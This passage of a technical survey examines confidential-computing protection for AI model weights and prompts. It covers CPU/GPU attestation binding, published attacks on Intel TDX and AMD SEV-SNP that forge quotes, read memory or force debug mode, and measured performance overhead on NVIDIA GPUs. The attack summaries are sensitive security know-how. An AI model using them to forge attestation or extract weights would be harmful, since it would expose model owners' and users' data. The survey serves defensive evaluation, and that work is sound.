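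The connection can't be trusted if the quote doesn't cover the driver, because a modified driver could submit another GPU's report. It also can't be trusted if an attacker can forge the quote, for example with a signing key extracted as in the TEE.fail attack. The attacker could forge a quote for a nonexistent VM, submit it with a report from a genuine GPU, and have the broker encrypt W to a key the attacker chose. Checking the GPU more thoroughly wouldn't help, because its evidence would be real.

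### CENSUS's chain on Google Cloud

CENSUS had to connect the two checks by hand because Intel's combined attestation didn't work on Google Cloud in April 2025. The servers had Intel Sapphire Rapids processors and H100 GPUs, and Google offered them only as a private preview.

The client sent a challenge to a program in the VM. The program created a key pair and a TLS certificate, and put the challenge and a hash of the certificate in its TDX quote. After checking the quote, the client opened a TLS connection and confirmed that the server's certificate matched the hash. The program then attested the GPU and returned NVIDIA's token over that connection. The client checked the token and uploaded its workload, also over TLS.

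This establishes that the GPU token came from the attested VM, which is an improvement on two unrelated results. It doesn't prove that the GPU is in the same server, because the client still relies on the VM's program and driver to report the right GPU. The VM's program also chooses the GPU's challenge, so the client relies on it to ensure that the token is fresh. The client could remove this second dependence by choosing the challenge itself.

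### A standard result for the CPU and GPU

Kostal and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, propose a common token format for combined attestation results from TDX VMs and NVIDIA GPUs on Azure. The token has separate sections for the TDX hardware, the VM's software and each GPU. It can also include a temporary public key for delivering secrets, like p in the example.

One optional field records whether all the components are "provably bound to each other", and its value can be true, false or unknown. Under the proposed rule, an owner releases secrets only if the verifier has established that every component is trusted and bound to the rest. A common field would let brokers enforce this rule consistently. But the draft doesn't define how a verifier should establish that the components are trusted and bound, so the strength of the proof would depend on the verifier.

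Another field records the purpose of the GPU's evidence. A GPU can produce reports for the data centre's own hardware checks as well as for a confidential VM, and a broker can use this field to reject a report made for the wrong purpose. The field can also show whether a GPU uses a staging buffer or TDISP. TDISP could provide a stronger connection because the CPU's security manager sets up the link itself.

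The draft assumes that the hardware stays fixed after setup and that the host can't add a GPU while the VM is running. It also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink, which excludes the usual way of running a model too large for one GPU. The draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and is not an adopted standard. The May 2026 version was set to expire on 22 November.

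### Proving which data centre a VM is in

Rezabek and colleagues address how to verify that a VM is running in a trusted data centre and not on a machine that an attacker can physically tamper with, which an ordinary TDX quote doesn't show. In their "mix-and-match" attack, a dishonest operator runs the VM on its own hardware and forwards requests for TPM evidence to a server in a real cloud data centre. Each piece of evidence is valid, but together they make the VM appear to be running in that data centre.

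Their defence, Data Center Execution Assurance, combines the CPU maker's evidence with a TPM certificate from the cloud provider. On a server rented without the provider's hypervisor, it works as follows:

1. As the server starts, its physical TPM records hashes of the hypervisor and the vTPM software.
2. The vTPM creates a signing key that works only if those hashes match approved values. The physical TPM signs the public half of this key.
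3. The VM includes a hash of the vTPM's public key in its TDX quote.
4. The verifier checks that this key signed the vTPM's evidence, that the two sets of boot measurements agree, and that the physical TPM has a certificate from the cloud provider.

Two servers with the same software produce the same hashes, so the matching measurements don't identify a server. The provider's certificate identifies the physical TPM, and the signed vTPM key connects that TPM to the VM. Under the assumptions of their model, Rezabek and colleagues proved the design secure against a host that controls all the software. They also built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with TDX.

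The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware and that the provider issues its certificates honestly. The guarantee is weaker for an ordinary cloud VM, where the provider also runs the vTPM. AMD SEV-SNP lacks the runtime measurement registers that the method needs. The design gives owners no extra protection against physical attacks by the cloud provider.

The method also ties the VM to a server chassis, not to a GPU. A provider could extend it by certifying which GPUs it has installed in each chassis, since NVIDIA's results include a unique GPU identifier. The verifier would then have to trust the provider to keep that record accurate as technicians replaced parts.

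### What the evidence doesn't identify

The GPU's evidence doesn't identify the model or program that ran, so it would look the same if the GPU ran a different model. The GPU measures its firmware before the customer's model and programs arrive as encrypted data. Intel's sample token lists the GPU's identity, firmware versions, certificate checks and debugging status, but no container, process or weights.

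The owner can fill part of this gap on the CPU side. A measured VM image can contain the approved inference program, and that program can check a hash of the weights before loading them. This works only if the measurements cover enough of the software.

A test by CENSUS shows how easily a quote can leave software unmeasured. The kernel measurement in the VM's quote matched the value CENSUS had predicted, but the register that normally covers applications was still zero. The setup also installed NVIDIA's driver with a script at first boot, after the kernel had started. Unless the measured software verifies such a driver before loading it, the quote doesn't show which driver is running. CENSUS recommends Linux features that check files against known hashes, such as dm-verity.

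Evidence can also go out of date. According to Nertney, the GPU's hardware prevents firmware changes until the next reset, so that part of the report stays accurate for longer. But the VM's software can change minutes after the quote, for instance if an attacker exploits a bug in the inference server. NVIDIA's reference design lists application vulnerabilities among the risks it doesn't cover.

A matching hash identifies software but doesn't show that the software is safe. CENSUS could match the VM's firmware with a measurement from Google's tools, but Google hadn't published the source code. There was also no public way to rebuild Intel's TDX Module and compare the result.

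The owner must also trust the companies that issue the keys used in attestation. CENSUS found that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's quotes, so Intel could sign a false quote that would pass every certificate check, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. An owner who considers Intel a possible adversary would need a safeguard other than TDX attestation.

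## Attacks on the confidential VM and the server's memory

Parties other than Intel can also forge a quote. In October 2025, researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract a key used to authenticate a processor's quotes, and other researchers have since read and altered the memory of running confidential VMs. These attacks target the CPU side, where the GPU's protections have no effect, without breaking AES-GCM or the GPU's firewalls.

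### Why a break on the CPU side defeats the GPU's protection

The GPU accepts commands from anyone who has the right session keys. The driver sets up those keys inside the confidential VM, as Alibaba Cloud also describes for its own GPU servers. The VM's memory therefore contains the master secret and message counters as well as the weights and prompts.

An attacker who can read this memory can copy the weights while the VM is loading them. If the VM has already erased its copy, the attacker can take the master secret, derive all 44 keys and decrypt a recording of the PCIe traffic. An attacker who can also write to the memory could change the driver so that it copies the weights back out of the GPU. The GPU would carry out the altered driver's commands because they would have valid tags.

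An attacker can also use a forged quote to get the weight key from the owner's broker, which exposes the weights without an attack on the customer's VM.

Most published demonstrations target secrets other than GPU session keys, such as attestation and signing keys. That these attacks could also steal session keys is therefore an inference, but a safe one when an attack exposes all of a VM's memory.

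| Attack | Access | Equipment | Systems affected | Vendor reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Memory bus and host software | Under $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 memory | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (autumn 2025) | Memory bus and host software | Under $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Intel: out of scope, but an optional integrity mode helps |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Memory bus and host software | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
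| Fabricked (April 2026) | Hypervisor and boot firmware | None | SEV-SNP | AMD: firmware updates |
| DDRop (September 2026) | One short visit, then host software and boot firmware | $159 in parts | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| Mior (November 2026) | Hypervisor and boot firmware | A PCIe device, such as a graphics card | SEV-SNP | AMD: firmware updates, some still due in December |
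| Skyfall (November 2026) | Hypervisor | None | SEV-SNP | AMD: microcode and firmware updates |

### Encrypted memory without freshness

All four interposer attacks exploit the way server CPUs encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic, which means that the ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data:

C = Enc_K(address, P)

If a VM writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the memory bus both times. The channel to the GPU avoids this by using a new IV for every message.

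Someone recording the memory bus can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them. If a location can hold only a few values, the attacker can build a dictionary matching each ciphertext to its value. WireTap did this to SGX. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes. They used forged quotes against four blockchain networks.

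Deterministic encryption also doesn't provide freshness, the guarantee that a read returns the latest value written. If an attacker puts an old ciphertext back at its original address, it decrypts correctly, and the processor can't detect that the data are out of date. Battering RAM exploited this lack of protection by redirecting memory accesses from one address to another. Intel confirms that the researchers could read and write SGX-protected memory at will.

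WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, an older type of server memory. On 22 October 2025, the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) wrote that the attacks did not directly apply to DDR5 hardware or to TDX. TEE.fail appeared six days later and worked against both DDR5 hardware and TDX.

Guaranteeing freshness takes a lot of storage because the CPU has to keep a version number for every block of memory. One terabyte contains 2^34 (about 17 billion) blocks of 64 bytes. At 8 bytes each, the version numbers would take up 137 GB, far too much to store on the chip. They would have to be kept in main memory, where an attacker could restore old version numbers along with the old data, so they would need version numbers too.

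The usual solution is a tree. Eight version numbers fit in one block, so each level is an eighth of the size of the level below, and the CPU needs to keep only the top one on the chip. The number of levels, rounded up, is

levels = log_8(number of blocks)

This gives 8 levels for 512 MB and 12 for 1 TB. In the worst case, checking a single read from 1 TB of memory requires a dozen more reads, and a write has to update every level. An on-chip cache avoids many of these steps, but a cache of a given size covers a much smaller share of 1 TB than of 512 MB.

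TEE.fail, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that SGX on client processors had stronger encryption but supported only 512 MB of protected memory. Intel switched to deterministic encryption to support 1 TB on servers. It has told the researchers that a microcode update can't change the encryption hardware in current CPUs, so a fix will require new chips.

### TEE.fail and the borrowed GPU report

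TEE.fail uses a passive interposer, which records traffic on the memory bus without altering it. Earlier work estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000, and say that a hobbyist could do the same. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, as a dishonest operator would.

The researchers attacked an Intel server whose attestation status was up to date and extracted its Provisioning Certification Key. Intel certifies this key, which is then used to certify the key that signs quotes. With the extracted key, they could create their own signing key and produce valid TDX quotes for software running without any protection.

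Requiring the latest firmware doesn't stop this, because the server already had that firmware. The stolen key belongs to a single processor, but most verifiers accept a quote from any genuine one. As Keysight pointed out about the earlier SGX attacks, a verifier can't detect whether a stolen key produced the quote, so one compromised machine can be enough to get false quotes accepted across a whole service.

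The team then tested dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers in TDX VMs. They submitted a forged quote together with an NVIDIA attestation report from a GPU in a different computer, and the check passed. They did this with a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both of which passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any TEE. A user of the language model would have seen valid evidence for the CPU and the GPU while the operator could read every prompt.

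The GPU worked as designed, and its keys remained secret. The borrowed report passed because it isn't bound to a particular confidential VM, as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains. Honest software in the VM can normally provide that link, but here the quote meant to verify the software was false.

Protecting the attestation key better would not be enough, because Chuang and colleagues also extracted a private key directly from an SGX program on Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential contracts. They used that key to get the network's master key, without needing to forge a quote.

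Researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory. AMD added it after earlier attacks had shown how much the ciphertext could reveal. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, cites two such attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that recovered neural-network weights and user inputs. Ciphertext hiding does not stop someone tapping the memory bus from seeing the ciphertext.

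A passive interposer is better suited to stealing keys than to copying a model. The TEE.fail equipment monitored one memory channel at a time, and a dictionary of ciphertexts works only where values repeat. Copying 140 GB of weights this way looks impractical, but an operator who can forge an attestation quote doesn't need to do it.

Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Intel and NVIDIA's reference system for confidential AI uses fifth-generation Xeon processors.

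### DDRop and TDX's two memory modes

DDRop goes further than TEE.fail because its active interposer can drop selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if they were current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the parts at $159 per set when building ten, excluding labour and development. The attacker needs one short visit to install the board and can do everything else through software.

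The board also runs at the memory's normal speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the bus down, which made them easier to notice. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers describe DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas TEE.fail only read data from one.

On TDX, the attack targets the tables that determine which memory belongs to which VM. The TDX Module clears each new table before using it. If the interposer drops the writes that clear a table, the table keeps data that the attacker left there earlier. The attacker's own VM can then reach any address in the server's memory, and the method works every time.

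The attacker's next options depend on how the operator has configured TDX. The default mode, logical integrity, only tags memory as private or not. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds the integrity code that Intel recommended after Battering RAM. This code detects changes made under another VM's key.

| Result | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity (optional) |
|---|---|---|
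| Reading another VM's private memory | Shown | Not shown |
| Switching another VM into debug mode | Shown | Not shown |
| Giving the attacker's own VM a false launch measurement | Shown | Shown |

A VM in debug mode lets the host read its memory unencrypted. The debug setting is stored in memory encrypted under the VM's key, so an attacker who overwrites it can't control what the new value decrypts to. But the result is random bits, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debug mode on. The host can then copy the VM's memory and restore the original ciphertext. The VM keeps running, and its attestation status doesn't change. If the VM is an inference server, the copy would include the prompts in its memory and the master secret for the GPU channel.

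The false launch measurement matters more to a model owner. The attack works in both modes because the operator changes only their own VM's data. The operator starts a VM with a back door and replaces its measurement with that of the approved software. The TDX Module then produces a genuine report containing the false value. Unlike in TEE.fail, the operator doesn't need to borrow a GPU report, because the VM can have a real GPU in the same server. The VM would pass even a perfect check that the CPU and GPU belong together, and the broker would send it the weight key.

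Intel's recommendation is still worth following, since the researchers didn't demonstrate either attack against another customer's VM in that mode. But even with cryptographic integrity, attestation can't be trusted if an attacker can install an interposer.

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a more limited effect on AMD SEV-SNP, although SEV-SNP also lacks freshness. Intel and AMD acknowledged the findings and said the attack is outside their threat models because it requires physical access.

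### Fabricked and other attacks through software

An operator can carry out some attacks without physical access to the server. Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, requires only control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's boot firmware (UEFI). AMD's threat model treats both as untrusted.

The attack interferes with the table that records who owns each page of memory. AMD's secure processor fills in this table when SEV-SNP starts. The boot firmware configures the routes that data take inside the chip and is supposed to have the settings locked afterwards. Malicious firmware can skip the lock, which lets the hypervisor divert the secure processor's writes. The table never gets its protections, but SEV-SNP still reports that it started normally.

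The hypervisor can then switch a customer's VM into debug mode after the customer has checked its attestation. As with DDRop, each attempt has a 50% chance of success. The VM can't detect failed attempts. In 1,006 trials, Schlüter and colleagues needed 1.97 attempts on average, which took 1.59 milliseconds. They also gave a modified VM the measurement of a harmless one, which worked every time.

The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor, on a motherboard that accepts modified firmware. Many boards accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, but this is a weak obstacle for large cloud companies, which often have their own boards. The researchers didn't try the attack on a rented cloud server because it might have permanently disabled the server.

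AMD treated Fabricked, unlike the interposer attacks, as a vulnerability and released updates. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the updates also cover Zen 3 and Zen 4. Once a fix exists, a key broker can refuse servers with older firmware, which isn't possible with a flaw in the memory-encryption hardware.

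Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw in August 2025, about eight months before it became public. They point out that cloud providers have to learn of such flaws before their customers do so they can install the fix, even though the provider may be the attacker.

Two more attacks on SEV-SNP became public in November 2026. *Mior*, also from ETH Zurich, again corrupts the ownership table, but through a separate flaw. It diverts the secure processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, such as a graphics card, which can return the values needed to pass the secure processor's checks. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the debug-mode attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding on. AMD planned to send server makers the platform firmware for Mior in December, after which customers have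 to wait for their server maker's update.

To use Skyfall, an attacker needs to control only the hypervisor. The attack reads data that a VM has left in the processor's cache. Its developers, from ETH Zurich and Google, used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test VM. An owner who stores encrypted weights on the operator's disk relies on such a key. The test was easier than a real theft because they had changed the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could instead run the VM one step at a time until the key appears.

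Intel's processors have had software flaws too. In August 2026, Intel (2026) released firmware updates for TDX Module flaws that it rated as high severity. Some of these flaws could disclose information. Schlüter and colleagues couldn't test Fabricked's approach on TDX because Intel doesn't document how it checks the boot firmware's settings. A review by Google's Project Zero found no weakness in those checks but complained about the lack of source code. The absence of a published attack of this kind is therefore only modest evidence that TDX resists it.

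### Whether physical attacks can be out of scope

Intel didn't assign a vulnerability number to WireTap or Battering RAM because it excludes physical attacks. AMD excludes them too, and the position has some merit. Guaranteeing freshness for a terabyte of memory would slow every customer's work, and an attacker needs access to both the server room and the host's software to use an interposer. A large cloud provider can give those two kinds of access to different employees, guard the building and inspect its machines. The exclusion therefore matters little to a customer who trusts the provider as a company but worries about a rogue administrator or another tenant.

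A customer who distrusts the operator is in a much weaker position, because the operator decides who enters the building and already controls the host's software, so it can easily combine the two kinds of access. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that someone could tamper with memory modules during shipping, or that a government could compel access. The equipment costs $159, so its price would not deter someone from stealing a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

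The risk is greatest when anyone can supply the hardware. Some blockchain networks accept any server with a valid quote, wherever it is. The WireTap paper recommends that they require permission as well as a valid quote before trusting a server. The same advice applies to an AI service that rents GPUs from many small, unknown hosts.

Intel advises checking a platform's physical protection and says that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun checking a server's location or accepting only listed processors. These measures can keep out an unknown host, but they require the customer to trust whoever guards the approved building, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

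TEE.fail also shows that current servers with Intel or AMD processors don't meet NVIDIA's goal of preventing leaks through interposers on DDR memory. DDRop shows the same for servers with Intel processors.

### Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks repeatedly read one row of cells in a memory chip, which can disturb neighbouring rows and flip bits in them. GPUBreach and GPUThor demonstrated Rowhammer on workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory.

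These GDDR6 results don't show whether a bit-flip attack would work on the H100 or B200, which use HBM. How easily bits flip depends on the design of the memory chips and on their error correction.

Confidential mode also makes it harder for the host to attempt a Rowhammer attack on the GPU's memory. Rowhammer normally requires a program running on the GPU, and in confidential mode only the customer's VM can start programs there. An attacker who could run programs from inside the VM would usually already have access to the weights and prompts. The main exception is a service that runs programs from several users in one VM, where one user might try to corrupt another's data or access memory outside their own share. The host can still access the small unprotected part of the GPU's memory, but only over PCIe, which is probably too slow for the rapid, repeated reads that Rowhammer needs.

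The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell is closer to the cards in those experiments, because its memory is also outside the GPU's package. It encrypts that memory, which would make a flipped bit harder to exploit if each flip scrambles a whole block when the GPU decrypts it. Encryption doesn't prevent the flip, so an attacker might still corrupt a model's answers or crash the program.

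## The cost in speed

Confidential mode barely slows a GPU's calculations. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) timed large matrix multiplications on a B300, which ran at 99.8% of normal speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications, run without contacting the CPU in between, took 0.12% longer than normal. These results are consistent with the GPU leaving its main memory unencrypted. Nearly all of the slowdown comes from communication between the CPU and GPU or between GPUs.

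Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025), in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, divide a program's running time into four parts, shown here in slightly simplified form:

T = (1 − α) × copying + launching + (1 − β) × computing + other

Here α is the share of copying that overlaps with other work, and β is the share of computing done while the CPU is still launching more work. Confidential mode slows copying and launching. It also lowers α, because copies that used to run in the background now make the CPU wait. Computing time changes little on the H100 unless a program uses UVM to fetch memory pages on demand, because each page then needs encryption. The worst case in Yang and colleagues' slides was a GPU program that took 164,000 times as long.

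The most detailed Blackwell measurements come from Asad and Grunseid, who tested eight B200s in June 2026. They ran each workload twice on one server with the same disks and GPUs, changing only the GPU's confidential setting and whether the VM was a TDX VM, so the measured difference includes TDX's overhead. They also rebooted between runs, because earlier programs had left a GPU in a bad state that raised the measured overhead on one workload from 2% to 16%. Their employer, Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang's employer, Phala, both sell confidential computing and benefit from low overhead figures.

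### Copying data and loading weights

The CPU encrypts data for the GPU in software. On Asad and Grunseid's server, one core could encrypt about 13.9 GB per second, and copies to the GPU reached nearly 10 GB per second. More threads didn't help, and with 16 the speed fell to 5.4 GB per second. Asad and Grunseid conclude that only one core per GPU encrypts at a time.

That limit probably applies to each CUDA context, since the tests used only one. Yin and Wang measured transfers to a B300 at 11 GB per second from one context and 34 GB per second from several processes, compared with 55 GB per second without protection.

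NVIDIA's figure for the H100 was lower, at about 4 GB per second, and Asad and Grunseid themselves give 3.5 GB per second in another passage without explaining the difference. The type of memory may be part of the reason. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that "pinned" memory, which the GPU can normally read directly, loses its speed advantage in confidential mode. On a B300, the transfer speed with pinned memory fell from 55.7 GB per second to between 4 and 11, while the speed with ordinary memory fell only from 19.2 to 15.

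For a model with 140 GB of weights, the copy alone would take:

140 / 51.6 ≈ 2.7 seconds without protection

140 / 10 = 14 seconds at the higher encrypted speed

140 / 3.5 = 40 seconds at the lower one

The loading software can add far more than this. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 63 GB model in confidential mode with the default loader of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. At 0.22 GB per second, the load was too slow for encryption to be the main limit. A loader that opened eight CUDA contexts in advance and copied through all of them took 8.4 seconds. The 34-fold difference is between two loaders that both ran in confidential mode, although Yin and Wang describe it as a slowdown caused by that mode.

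The extra seconds matter little when a server loads one model and runs it for weeks, but they add up when it keeps switching models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports 45% to 70% more throughput with protection off when several models were swapped in and out of one H100. This means confidential mode reduced throughput by 31% to 41%.

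### Why many small commands are expensive

The CPU has to submit each GPU program separately, and generating one token can take hundreds of submissions. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds (µs) per submission with protection off and 15.7 µs with it on. Waiting for the GPU to finish took about the same time in both modes. Verma and Drean found a similar ratio on a B300, where the time per submission rose from 7.4 to 26 µs.

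A CUDA graph avoids most of this overhead. It records a sequence of GPU programs once, so the CPU can then start them all with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with an artificial decode step, the work of generating the next token for each of eight requests. The step had 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, plus one final multiplication, for a total of 181 submissions.

| How the CPU submits the step | Protection off | Protection on | Rise |
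|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate submissions | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs |

With separate submissions, the step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. With a graph, it took 3.6% longer. Asad and Grunseid explain the difference by multiplying the number of submissions by the extra cost of each:

181 × (15.7 − 3.45) ≈ 2,217 µs

This leaves 1,497 µs, or 40% of the rise, which they don't explain. Some of it could come from losing the overlap between CPU and GPU work. With protection off, 181 submissions take about 624 µs, but sending them separately made the step only 144 µs longer than using a graph, so the CPU must have done the other 480 µs of submitting while the GPU was busy. If confidential mode prevents that overlap, those 480 µs are added to the step.

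About 1,017 µs remain, or 5.6 µs per submission. Real submissions may take longer than the one in the basic test. Asad and Grunseid describe their extra 12 µs as a minimum, and they measured about 31 µs per submission when all eight GPUs were set up together in confidential mode. The overlap may also persist, with each submission in the example taking about 35 µs.

Real serving software often can't put a whole step into one graph. vLLM splits each step at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 submissions. With eight requests at a time, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode added 2.28 milliseconds per step and cut throughput by a third. They point out that 185 submissions at about 12 µs each would explain the whole increase. But the same formula left 40% of the increase in their simpler test unexplained, so the match is less convincing than it looks.

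Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown to small copies instead. They profiled vLLM on a B300 with 128 requests at a time and found 1,138 copies that each took 1,357 µs longer in confidential mode. Together these made up 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. However, vLLM got no faster when they changed the code to reuse memory for these copies, whereas a change to its scheduling helped a lot. The program may have been waiting for other work during those copies. Both studies could be right about their own tests, since a fixed delay per submission matters less when each step serves 128 requests.

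### Disagreement about the command path

Researchers have not agreed on why submissions become slower. Asad and Grunseid attribute the extra time to the encrypted channel for remote procedure calls to the GSP, citing Gu and colleagues. But Gu and colleagues found management traffic on that channel and inferred that CUDA sends its commands through SEC2 or the copy engines.

Yang and colleagues describe a third route, in which a command from the driver triggers a hypercall, a request that passes control from the VM to the TDX Module and then to the hypervisor. NVIDIA mentions encryption and launch overhead but doesn't identify the path. Verma and Drean found that most of the delay came from setup before encryption, and say that only NVIDIA can explain it. They also found that the overhead doubled from one GPU to two on Blackwell, but not on Hopper.

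### Reading back each token

After each decode step, the GPU sends the chosen tokens to the CPU. Serving software normally makes this copy asynchronous, so the CPU can prepare the next step without waiting. In confidential mode, the same function call blocks until the copy is done, so the GPU finishes its step and sits idle until the CPU submits the next one.

This problem caused the largest slowdown in Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU tests. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model with the standard release of SGLang, another serving program, and lost 34% to 39% of throughput. At the highest load, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%.

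The remedy is to let a separate CPU thread wait for the copy while the main thread continues with the next step. This cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. With this and other patches, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% of its speed across a range of loads. The loss reached 6.5% in the worst of ten further tests, which used long prompts and long answers.

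A simpler fix is to turn off vLLM's asynchronous scheduling, which depends on background copies. In Yin and Wang's tests on a B300, this raised confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection. They also tried a separate thread, which raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second and closed about half of the gap to the unprotected 6,020. They say it closes up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the new throughput as a share of the unprotected throughput.

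### Traffic between GPUs

Patches to the serving software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. Encryption reduces bandwidth and adds latency. Asad and Grunseid found that a small write from one B200 to another took 14.5 µs with encryption, up from 3.7 µs. The overhead therefore depends on how often the GPUs exchange data.

MiniMax-M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its 229 billion weights for each token. In tests with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, confidential computing reduced its throughput by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. With four GPUs, the model still produced 94% as many tokens as with eight. Using no more GPUs than the model needs is therefore one way to reduce the overhead.

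Shorter answers cost more:

| Answer length | Throughput lost on eight GPUs |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

The GPUs process the whole prompt at once, so they exchange a large amount of data before the first token. Each later token requires much less, so a longer answer spreads the initial delay over more tokens. These figures come from single runs and can be off by about two percentage points, which is why the last one differs from the 3% measured in repeated runs.

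The loss in speed also depends on how the model is divided among GPUs. With tensor parallelism in the attention layers, one model's loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In another model, each request's attention calculations ran on one GPU, and only its experts, the parts that a mixture-of-experts model selects from, were divided. Its loss fell from 11% to 2% over the same range.

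Encryption may explain only part of the slowdown. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 µs to each small exchange between Blackwell GPUs, and 9 to 13 µs on Hopper, even though NVLink is unencrypted there. They suspect that NVIDIA's firmware adds a fixed setup delay. If so, NVIDIA might be able to reduce some of the overhead that Asad and Grunseid call a hardware limit.

### Comparing the serving results

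Asad and Grunseid put the overhead of serving at 1% to 3% when the system is well configured and 30% to 40% when it isn't. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. In NVIDIA's tests of Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 system with patched software, throughput was 2.0% to 7.5% lower than without protection for prompts of 1,024 tokens, and 1.0% to 3.6% lower for prompts of 8,192. NVIDIA turned off an SGLang option that speeds up communication between GPUs in the unprotected runs, so the loss compared with the fastest unprotected setup could be larger.

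The two sets of figures agree more closely than their headline numbers do. With 32 requests at a time and 1,024 tokens in both the prompt and the answer, NVIDIA measured a 6.3% loss in speed. Asad and Grunseid ran that combination twice, with a different model, and measured losses of 5.2% and 7.0%. Their headline figure is lower because it comes from longer answers.

Wang, Waqas and Smith, who work at Mozilla's Anonym, tested two models on Google Cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). They report throughput gaps of 11.5% to 20.2% under steady load, calculated as a percentage of the slower, confidential speed. As a percentage of the unprotected speed, which the other studies use, the loss is 10% to 17%. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode, so an operator who measured it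 only under light load could buy too few GPUs. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate the causes.

Earlier Hopper studies found smaller losses. Phala's *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024) reported an overhead below 5% for most queries, and Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured 4% to 8% with a 7-billion-parameter model. A faster GPU can increase the percentage overhead because it shortens the computation but not the communication. Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on a B300 with the same workload, although the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM.

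| Study | Hardware and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched SGLang | Usually under 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, patched SGLang, long answers | 1.5% or about 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 system, patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, standard vLLM, heavily loaded | 13–28% |
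| Wang and colleagues | One H100, software not named | 10–17% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, vLLM | 4–8% |

### Training

Communication between GPUs also slows training. Asad and Grunseid trained two models on eight B200s. A step took 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model (15.8 seconds instead of 13.95) and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model. When they trained the first model with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, the overhead rose to 24% because the calculations took less time and communication made up more of each step.

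Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil sells confidential AI services, measured larger losses. When they trained all of a model's weights, throughput fell by 18% on eight H200s and 21% on eight B300s. It fell by about 30% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. LoRA reduces the computation but still needs much of the same coordination.

An older study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found much larger slowdowns. Training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, though sending data in larger batches cut the GPT-2-XL figure to about three. These results probably don't describe current products. Lee and colleagues assumed encrypted NVLink, which Hopper doesn't have, and Verma and Drean say that the only earlier study of several Hopper GPUs, apparently this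 one, used emulated drivers.

### Encrypting data ahead of time

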